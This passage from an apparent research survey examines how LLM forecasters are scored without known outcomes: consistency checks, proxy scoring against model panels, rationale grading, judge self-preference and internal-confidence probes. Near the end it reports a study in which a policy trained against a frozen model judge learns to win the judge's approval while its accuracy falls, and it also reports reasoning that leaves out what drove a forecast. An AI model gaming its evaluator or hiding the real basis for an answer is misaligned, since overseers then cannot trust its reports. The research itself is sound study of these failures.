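| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
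| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best. Negation, the simplest check, was unreliable, and on the news questions the forecasters that did better on it were somewhat less accurate. A second measure compares each contradiction with the random variation expected from a forecaster that simulates the future many times. It gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

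These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and general ability explains part of them. Paleka and colleagues also compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that includes no forecasting, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The combined arbitrage measure therefore predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did.

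In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a later study of fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked 14 separate questions about the ranges and their combinations. Their trader can stake at most one unit in total, and her guaranteed profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one forecast moves. The two 60% forecasts would give a profit of 0.10, because the smallest change moves each by ten points.

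The rank correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91. But profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A model could therefore become far more consistent without becoming much more accurate. Some models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have affected their accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar looked more closely at gpt-oss-120b, the most consistent of the fifteen. Its contradictions were mostly not random, since it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers helped only a little. The contradictions almost disappeared when all 14 questions appeared in one prompt. This may be why most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two consistency checks that compare their probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. These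 checks are little help in ranking the models because nearly all of them pass.

### What happens when a forecaster becomes consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates logically related questions, gets a forecast on each from GPT-4o-mini, and returns the forecast that the trader would have chosen. If GPT-4o-mini gave each candidate 60%, the system would answer 50%. The researchers also fed the system its own corrected forecasts, up to four times in a row.

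The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used (negation, paraphrase and expected evidence), but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The test was preliminary and used one small model, because each extra round multiplies the number of forecasts the system has to request.

General ability improves both consistency and accuracy, which is one reason the correlation between them across models may not hold when a single model is made more consistent. A stronger model is better at spotting that two questions are opposites and at weighing evidence about an election. Correcting a model's answers, or training it to avoid contradictions, can make its forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate.

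A forecaster that always answers 50% is consistent by most of the checks, even though its answers carry no information about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. By the conditions in the table, it passes seven of the ten and fails only "but" and the two conditional checks. Those three had the highest correlations with the Brier score on the news questions, and without them the remaining checks would not catch this forecaster.

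More checks rule out the constant answer, but some bad forecasters still pass. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which trains models with an arbitrage penalty, found signs of a similar problem. At least part of the apparent improvement in consistency in larger models came from degenerate answers given with more confidence.

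Correcting contradictions guarantees a small gain in accuracy, but only across the whole set of forecasts. If a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, changing both forecasts to 50% lowers their total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whatever happens. For any rule that only adds or compares probabilities, moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent set always lowers their total squared error, because the real outcomes are themselves consistent. The gain in this example averages only 0.01 per question, and a single forecast can still get worse. If the event happens, the squared error of its own forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

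A contradiction also doesn't show which forecast is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one percentage point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

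The paper uses a second model to reconcile conflicting forecasts. GPT-5.1 first forecasts a group of related questions, then a smaller Qwen model reads all the forecasts and arguments together and revises the forecasts. The researchers trained the Qwen model with a penalty that gave about equal weight to the Brier score on resolved questions, contradictions, and distance from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

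| Way of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten independent forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use the trained Qwen model | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, while the trained model removed fewer and improved accuracy the most. When the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts from the trained model, its gain fell to 2.7%, about the same as from the simple correction. So the reasoning contained useful information, but the model that made good use of it had been trained on outcomes.

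OpenForecaster provides evidence of the reverse effect, since training it on outcomes reduced most kinds of consistency violation.

### Scoring against other models' forecasts

Another substitute for the outcome is the combined forecast of other models. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) introduced this approach, which is closely related to peer prediction. One simple version, which Himmelstein (2021) described in a talk, is the squared distance between a forecast and the combined forecast. Another is the Brier score the forecast would get on average if the combined forecast were the correct probability. On any single question the two differ only by a constant, so they rank forecasts the same way.

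The second version uses the crowd as a judge that hasn't seen the outcome, so training on the crowd's forecasts helps only where they are closer to the truth than the policy's.

Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, score each model against an extremized average of the other models' forecasts, meaning an average moved further from 50%. They convert each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), take the mean, multiply it by a number greater than 1 and convert the result back to a probability.

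Extremizing makes sense because people with different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%. Together, the three clues justify about 93%, but the average forecast is still 70%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 3 gives the correct 93%. More generally, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that a weighted average of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident unless all the weight goes to a forecaster who knows everything the others know.

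Hege and Kutyniok found that these proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and other outcome-based measures on existing forecasts by language models. The proxy scores predicted a model's future performance almost as well as its past Brier scores did, and they varied much less over time. The results depended heavily on the method of averaging. Plain means and medians could do poorly, while the extremized average of log-odds gave consistently strong correlations.

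Proxy scores vary less because they don't depend on how each event turns out. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has only a small average lead over one who says 60%, and individual outcomes easily hide it. If both are scored against a panel forecast of 70%, the better forecaster wins by exactly 0.01 every time. But if the panel forecast is 60%, the worse forecaster wins just as reliably. A steady proxy score therefore shows that the panel is stable, but it isn't evidence that the panel is right.

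Panels of similar models can go wrong in several ways, one of which is relying on the same information. Suppose the three forecasters who said 70% had all read the same article, and 70% is the right answer. Extremizing by the same factor still produces 93%. Scored against 93%, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of less than 0.001, while the correct forecast of 70% gets 0.052. Scored against actual outcomes, the 90% forecast would have a worse expected Brier score than the 70% forecast, 0.25 compared with 0.21.

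A family of models can also outvote a better forecaster. Suppose four models from one family say 80%, a fifth model from another developer says 60%, and the true chance is 60%. Each member of the family faces a panel of three relatives and the outsider, whose average log-odds correspond to 76%, so its penalty is about 0.002. The outsider faces four models that all say 80%, and its penalty is 0.04, more than twenty times as large. (These figures leave out extremizing, which would make the outsider's disadvantage larger in absolute terms.)

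Choosing panel members from different developers may not prevent shared bias, since models from Google and OpenAI both overestimated how often events happened on FutureSearch's questions. A model that had corrected this bias would score worse than the rest against their plain average. Extremizing could reduce the bias in forecasts below 50%, since doubling the log-odds turns 40% into 31%. But it also turns 60% into 69%, which would add to the bias where the panel was already too high.

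Using proxy scores as a training reward is also risky if the panel consists of copies of the policy. If each round of training moves the policy all the way to the extremized average, and copies of the new policy form the next panel, the forecasts become more extreme every round. If the log-odds double each time, a 60% forecast becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Majority-vote training leads to the same false certainty. Hege and Kutyniok's correlations do not rule out this problem, because they come from existing forecasts rather than from models trained to maximize a proxy score.

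### Returning to an open question

A forecaster can also learn by returning to a question before it resolves. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that does this without changing the model's weights. On each visit, the agent searches for evidence and makes a prediction, and the system notes the prediction, the arguments on both sides, the sources used and any remaining doubts. From the second visit on, an editing step compares these notes and can change a short list of instructions for the next visit.

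The instructions cover what to follow, how to find and check evidence, and when to remain unsure. The editor can add at most two instructions per visit and can't store answers or facts. Milkyway looks for mistakes in the method, such as a source the agent should have checked sooner, whereas recursive forecasting uses the later forecast to score the earlier one.

One question asked for a figure on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. The agent first took its number from an unrelated ranking and answered 35.20. A model can find this mistake without knowing the outcome, by comparing the source with the wording of the question. On the agent's second visit, its answer dropped to 5.46. It received its first edited instructions on the third visit, so they can't explain the main correction. The editor told it to ignore such rankings and go to the page for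 inbound migration, and its final answer was 5.24. A version without stored instructions finished at 27.18.

Wei and colleagues compared Milkyway with other agents on one week of FutureX and on 216 questions from FutureWorld. The maximum score is 100, and every agent in the table used GPT-5.4.

| Agent | FutureX | FutureWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search | 44.07 | 52.37 |
| MemEvolve with Flash-Searcher, which learned from earlier resolved questions | 53.80 | 60.84 |
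| MiroFlow, which answers in a single run | 57.55 | 66.27 |
| Milkyway | 60.85 | 69.05 |

Milkyway had the best overall score on both, although MiroFlow did better on FutureWorld's yes-or-no questions. The FutureWorld score rewards correct options and numbers close to the truth, so it doesn't measure whether the agent's probabilities were accurate. Milkyway also got several visits per question, while the single-run agents got only one. Even on FutureWorld, it is unclear how much the edited instructions contributed. The paper states that Milkyway visited each question three times, but according to an appendix, the first three of the five days had only one eligible visit and don't test the instructions.

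A separate experiment kept the number of visits equal. Agents forecast the same questions on each of the four days before resolution, with no memory, with free-form notes, or with Milkyway's edited instructions. The table shows their scores on the first and last day.

| Model and questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Edited instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 35 questions from 5 May | 49.6 → 50.4 | 46.4 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 58.0 |
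| GPT-5.4, 28 questions from 6 May | 53.0 → 60.8 | 56.0 → 63.8 | 50.0 → 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 28 questions from 6 May | 56.5 → 60.2 | Not run | 55.5 → 68.5 |
| GLM-5.1, 28 questions from 6 May | 60.5 → 65.0 | Not run | 55.0 → 70.5 |

In all four comparisons, final scores were higher with the edited instructions than with no memory, by 5.5 to 8.3 points, but three of the comparisons use the same 28 questions. Wei and colleagues compare gains instead and report an advantage of 9.1 to 13.1 points, which overstates the effect. No agent had any stored instructions on the first day, so the lower starting scores in the last column must be due to chance, and they make the later gains look bigger.

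Part of any improvement comes from reading newer articles. To separate this from the effect of self-assessment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 agents forecast 28 questions from 6 May four times on the same day, with the same evidence cutoff each time.

| Change from first to last forecast | No memory | Free-form notes | Edited instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, with new evidence | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
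| Four rounds on one day, with the same evidence | −1.5 | −12.2 | +5.7 |

If the results are taken at face value, new evidence improved the agent without memory by about 9 points and the agent with edited instructions by about 11. The edited instructions added about 9 points when new evidence arrived and 7 when it didn't. Self-assessment would then help nearly as much as several days of news.

But chance alone could explain differences of this size. In the same-day experiment, the agent without memory scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9 in four successive rounds with the same questions and evidence cutoff. Those scores span 22 points, while the largest benefit Wei and colleagues report from the edited instructions is 13.1, though they argue that the benefit comfortably exceeds the variation between rounds. The free-form notes, also a kind of self-assessment, lowered the score by 12.2 points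 when no new evidence came in, but that result could also be noise.

Once the outcome is known, Milkyway can also use it to decide which instructions to keep. The experiments don't measure whether the instructions it keeps help on other questions.

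## Grading forecast reasoning, and how models rate their own work

Milkyway's edited instructions depend on a model recognizing what was wrong with earlier reasoning. Developers would like to use such judgements more widely, because language models usually explain their forecasts and another model can grade the explanations right away. These grades are useful only if better explanations tend to accompany more accurate forecasts. The most detailed evidence on this comes from explanations that people wrote.

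### Sixty patterns in human rationales

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecasting tournament on world events that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could add a written rationale. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales.

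GPT-4o read each rationale together with the question, the resolution rules and the forecast, and scored it on 60 patterns. A pattern got 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clear. One pattern is reasoning from how often similar events happened in the past, and another is oversimplifying a complicated situation. The researchers predicted in advance whether each pattern would go with better or worse forecasts. They then combined the scores into a single number using a regression fitted to the forecasts' accuracy, and tested the regression on rationales that had not been used to fit it.

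They measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging the person's standing against others on the same questions over a season.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's pattern scores | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
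| GPT-4o's pattern scores, applied to a separate 2025 study | 0.16 | 0.46 |

As a rough guide, if scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that the higher-scoring of two forecasts was more accurate 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be more accurate 67% of the time. Correlations for single forecasts are low partly because single outcomes are noisy, and averaging over many questions removes much of that noise. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly less than the pattern scores did in the same comparison.

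GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they may have included the outcomes of the tournament questions. Karvetski and colleagues also applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a different study, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025 (last row of the table). The correlations fell only slightly, so memorized outcomes can't explain most of the result.

The scores were much better for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted the tournament forecasts into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale between the lowest group and the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The researchers also used the scores to select 10 or 20 of the first 30 forecasts on each question, but this barely improved the combined forecast. The median already limits the influence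 of bad forecasts, and the scores were little help in identifying the best of the rest. Selecting people by their average scores worked better.

A judge can check some of the most useful patterns before the event. The largest positive weight went to forecasts that matched their rationales, and the largest negative weights went to extreme confidence and to citing only evidence for a favoured outcome. For example, a judge can spot a mismatch when a forecaster calls an event nearly impossible but gives it a 40% chance.

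These results also depended on outcomes, however, which were used to set the weights. Without outcomes, a developer would have had only the researchers' predictions about which patterns help and which hurt. Among patterns with a clear correlation, those predictions were right about the direction for 21 of 23 for single forecasts and 34 of 36 for forecasters. But a judge can't work out how much each pattern should count from its direction alone.

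### What human raters reward

People also had trouble with these weights. In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the rationales on a five-point scale. Their average ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern scores on the same rationales.

The raters generally liked the right features but misjudged how much each one mattered. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of a rationale (the square root of its word count), but length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. When the researchers considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet it barely affected the ratings. The raters also often disagreed with each other, and the average correlation between pairs was 0.33.

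This comparison favours GPT-4o because it was shown the probability that each rationale was meant to support, which the raters could not see, and because its weights had been fitted to outcomes from earlier seasons. In the 2025 study, people rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts. Their ratings did slightly better than the pattern scores on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse on forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). Longer rationales again got higher ratings.

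Developers often validate a model judge by checking that its ratings agree with people's. If those people reward length, a judge that reproduces their ratings perfectly will reward length too.

### Comparing reasoning grades with Brier scores

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduces Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that includes grades for the explanations models write. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each explanation from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, the evidence it takes from them, how it weighs that evidence, how well the final probabilities follow, and its treatment of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 is also one of the forecasters, so it grades its own explanations too.

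To check the judge, people graded explanations from 170 events without knowing which model wrote them or what grade the judge gave. Their grades differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because grades that cluster together are easy to match. For example, a judge that gave every explanation a 3.5 would differ by only half a point from a person who gave only 3s and 4s.

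The benchmark also makes it possible to compare the grades with accuracy. The table shows Brier scores for all 1,367 events and for the 100 events sampled for the paper's detailed analyses.

| Model | Average reasoning grade | Brier score, all events | Brier score, 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
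| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 0.196 |

GPT-5 is first and Llama 4 Scout last on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash is second on reasoning but fourth on accuracy over all events. This may not be a mistake by the judge, because Gemini is also second on accuracy in the smaller sample, where the accuracy and reasoning rankings differ only in the order of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all eleven models and settings with reasoning grades in the paper, the rank correlation between those grades and accuracy over all events is about 0.89.

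The judge's grades therefore separate strong forecasters from weak ones fairly well. But as with consistency checks, general ability could explain much of the correlation. GPT-5's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that grades can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. From the highest setting to the lowest, its grade for weighing evidence fell from 4.14 to 3.26, while its Brier score rose only from 0.184 to 0.188.

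A training reward has to compare several attempts at one question by the same model, which is harder than ranking models because the differences can be subtle. In one example from Prophet Arena, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal from the same news summaries and market prices. GPT-4o gave a draw a 20% chance because Madrid had a new coach and an uncertain line-up. Gemini mentioned similar problems but gave a draw a 13% chance because Madrid had the better team and Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. A judge can confirm that both explanations use the evidence and reasonably support their numbers, but it has to make its own forecast to decide whether 20% or 13% is better.

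### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

An explanation may also omit what influenced the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The researchers work at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and at Eternis, which developed the forecaster. They removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time and checked whether its forecast and reasoning changed.

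In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does when the model answers the same question again. A judge that read only the reasoning in those 107 cases could not have told that the article mattered.

The model's reasoning showed its reliance on false evidence more clearly. When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model adopted the misleading claim and cited it on 81% of the questions. A judge could easily see that the forecast relied on the article, but it would also have to recognize the claim as doubtful. A frozen copy of the forecaster, given the same material, would probably accept it too.

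### Stated and internal confidence

A model also judges its own work whenever it states how likely its answer is to be right. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was overconfident in these estimates. When it gave an answer a 93% chance of being right, the answer was right 70% of the time, and when it gave a 75% chance, the answer was right 44% of the time.

The model's confidence also didn't fall as its answers became less consistent. When the researchers increased the randomness of its output, the share of attempts that agreed with its most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but its average confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%.

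Sarfati and colleagues then looked for a better estimate by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer would turn out to be correct. They did not change the model. They repeated the experiment on two GLM models. AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
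|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For the Eternis model, the probe improved calibration but was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An external calibrator fitted to the same outcomes might have done as well without using the model's internal states. The researchers' mathematics experiments support this possibility. On a model trained to state its confidence accurately, a standard adjustment to the stated numbers gave a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe ranked the answers better.

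The GLM probes also appeared to rank answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Some of this advantage could have come from attempts in which the models had already written an answer or probability in their reasoning. After the researchers excluded those attempts, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had a clear advantage, but GLM-4.7-Flash's could have been due to chance. At least one model therefore contained information about its correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect.

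This suggests that some models could assess themselves better than they currently do. But each GLM probe learned to extract the information by training on 11,835 attempts at questions with known answers. A model that only reads its own forecast and grades it has no such training, and may repeat the same distorted confidence. Self-assessment can also get worse on unfamiliar material. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed from the training questions, the Eternis model's stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.587, where 0.5 is chance.

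Asking a model for a probability works better than counting its yes or no answers. Researchers at Prophet Arena asked five models for a yes or no ten times on each market and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.165 when it gave a probability directly to 0.239 with this method, and the other four models also did much worse. This is probably because a model that assigns an event a 70% chance will usually answer yes every time, so the share ends up close to 100%.

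### Checking an answer while giving it

Developers can also ask a model to evaluate its ideas before it settles on a forecast. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers reported in 2025 that models forecast less accurately when a prompt told them to propose answers, evaluate them and select one. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, prompting models to set out their reasoning in a fixed structure did not significantly change the Brier score of any of the twelve models and settings.

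This may be partly because a model often settles on its answer before it starts reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B by making it answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Ranking the questions by its confidence also produced nearly the same order with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

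When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these cases, the right answer wasn't among the model's candidates, so choosing more carefully between them wouldn't have helped. A correct answer would have required a new candidate, most likely from better evidence. The Eternis models were far more accurate when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer. The 8B version was right on 86% to 94% of those questions, compared with 26% to 33% of the others.

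These results come from short-answer questions and one family of forecasters, and reasoning may contribute more for other questions or forecasters. They also cover only one attempt at a time, while a self-judge that reads several attempts can use evidence that only some of them mention.

### Three reasons to prefer one's own answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other judges do, after allowing for its general strictness. Suppose model A and two other models judge work by several models on a ten-point scale, with these results:

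| Judge | Score for A's work | Average score for other models' work |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Average of the two other judges | 7.4 | 6.9 |

Model A scores its own work one point higher than the other judges do. It also scores everyone else's work half a point higher than they do, so its self-preference is the difference, 0.5 points.

Model judges vary in strictness. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 requests that scientists and other users had sent to an AI agent, and three model judges scored the results without knowing which model had produced them. The judges ranked the models in broadly the same order but differed in how high they scored them. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models met the standard for acceptable work. Two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, although GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average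 score across all three.

Brueckner and colleagues describe judges' preference for their own writing as well established, crediting Panickssery and colleagues (2024). Hiding the models' names, as K-Bench did, does not remove this preference if a judge favors text in its own style. A model might also rate its own forecast highest because it repeats the same mistake when judging, or because the forecast is better.

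A model judging forecasts may favor its own because of their style, because it repeats the error behind them, or because they are more accurate. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and a model forecasts 60% because it misread an article. A copy of the model acting as judge may misread the article in the same way and choose 60% over a rival's 30%, however either forecast is written. If the model had forecast 30% and the rival 60%, the judge would be right to choose the model's forecast. Having another model rewrite both answers in a neutral style helps to isolate the effect of style, and comparing the judge's choices with outcomes over many questions helps to show whether it picks the more accurate forecasts.

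| Why the judge prefers its own answer | After neutral rewriting | Compared with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| It favours its own style | The preference disappears | The preferred forecasts are no better |
| It shares its own mistake | The preference remains | The preferred forecasts are worse |
| Its answer is better | The preference remains | The preferred forecasts are better |

When other judges give a forecast's reasoning a lower score than one judge does, they may have noticed a mistake or missed a good argument. Comparing the scores can't show which, because none of the judges knows the outcome.

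A model that judges its own forecasts against a rival's may choose correctly most of the time and still add very little. Suppose the model's forecasts beat the rival's on 60 of 100 resolved questions. As judge, the model picks its own forecast on 54 of those 60, but also on 32 of the 40 where the rival did better. It is right 62 times, and it would have been right 60 times by always picking its own forecast.

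### Families and shared mistakes

Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in Prophet Arena, showed no obvious favouritism, ranking its own reasoning fourth of the five models in the table. It may still have favoured itself, because other judges might have ranked it even lower. The published comparison with human grades is broken down by heading, not by model, so it doesn't show whether the judge was more generous to its own reasoning.

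A test with research topics also found no consistent preference for models from the judge's own family. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models read recent machine-learning papers and predicted five ideas that researchers would pursue over the following months. Judges then compared the predictions with later papers. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored GPT-4.1 below two Qwen2.5 models but above Qwen3.5. With one method of summarizing the earlier papers, at least one of the smaller Qwen2.5 model's five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1.

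The Qwen2.5 models may not have been better forecasters, since Li and colleagues found that the models' predictions were broader, and broad predictions are easier to match. Judges can also disagree when they use the rating scale. In one example, two papers about automated attacks on chatbots got the same marks for problem and method, but one got 2 for specificity and the other got 1, so only the first counted as a match. When a second judge, Qwen3.5-9B, scored the same predictions, its results for a forecaster trained from Qwen2.5 differed substantially from the first judge's.

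These judges could see the later papers, so they were doing a demanding kind of answer matching. The study is weaker evidence about how a judge would treat forecasts from related models before the outcome is known, when shared mistakes are likely to matter more than a shared style.

Models from the same family don't always make similar forecasts. In Prophet Arena, the forecasts of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout were further apart than those of almost any other pair, though both models received the same information. The GPT-5 forecasts were close together, but they came from the same model at different reasoning settings. The distance between forecasts is an imperfect measure of shared error. If an event has a 30% chance, forecasts of 50% and 90% are far apart, but both are too high.

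Models from different developers shared a bias towards yes on FutureSearch's questions, and models may show the same bias in Prophet Arena. The researchers there asked five models for the chance of yes and, separately, for the chance of no. Averaging the first answer with 100% minus the second improved calibration for the Grok, Gemini, Claude and Llama models but not for GPT-5.

A second judge from another developer also added little in the rationale study. Karvetski and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore all 55,463 rationales and averaged its scores with GPT-4o's. The correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts stayed at 0.19, and the correlation with forecasters' accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for Gemini alone.

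## Training against a judge of the same size or family

The most direct test of self-judging would be to train a forecaster on rewards from a judge of its own size or family that doesn't know the outcome, then score its forecasts against real events. None of the forecasting experiments described so far does all of this. Chandak and colleagues used a same-family judge but gave it the answer. Chai and colleagues hid the outcome, but their judge came from another developer. Chen and colleagues also hid it, but they didn't use the judge's advice to update the model's weights. The majority-vote experiments used mathematics problems rather than forecasting questions.

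Studies of other tasks match this setup more closely. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example, had the model in training judge its own answers. More recent studies cover mathematics, medical advice and the interpretation of human behaviour. Their results vary widely, depending on what the judge can check its opinion against and who scores the final test.

### Approval rises while accuracy falls

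In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang first fine-tuned both models on 2,000 worked solutions. Each model, now the policy being trained, then generated eight solutions to each new problem, and a frozen judge scored them without access to the correct answer. A solution received a higher reward the more strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was right. Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps and tested them on 200 held-out problems with known answers.

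One of the 12 pairings matched the larger policy with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a judge of the same size and family. The judge is a different model from the policy but solves about as many of the problems. Over 150 training steps, the judge's approval rate on the policy's held-out answers rose from 78% to 99%, while the share of those answers that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. This is judge exploitation, in which training raises the judge's approval without raising true accuracy.

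The largest gain in average accuracy in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points, which the equal-size pairing reached at step 40, before its accuracy fell. That is about one standard error, and each pairing was checked at least 20 times, so a gain of this size could be due to chance. Some individual runs gained up to 8.5 points, so Wang doesn't rule out small improvements.

Wang also trained both policies with the same recipe but rewarded correct answers instead of using a judge. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it had room to improve. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve when trained against them. They are a more likely cause of its declines. After 150 steps, its accuracy was 32% with rewards for correct answers, almost the same as at the start, but 9% with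 Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge.

A developer who looked only at the training problems would have missed this at first. In the equal-size pairing, the share of correct training answers rose from 49% to 66% in the first 50 steps. Wang found in four other pairings that such rises came mostly from less random answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers improved by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy always chose the most likely next word, the improvement was only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training with rewards for correct answers had the same early effect. A forecaster that learns to give its own average forecast improves in a similar way, because its answers vary less even though it hasn't learned anything new.

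The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

### Judge quality, size and family

Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows results for the larger policy, which started at 61% accuracy. A judge accepts an answer whose score passes a threshold that 80% of correct answers met before training.

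| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 54% → 91% | 44% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 47% |
| None (reward for correct answers) | | | 65% |

Using a judge from another family did not protect the policy's accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B had about the same AUC as the Qwen judge of the policy's own size, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount with either one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge did much less damage, even though it is from the policy's own family. By the end of training, even the largest judge in the table accepted over half of the wrong answers, and the policy was no more accurate than at the start.

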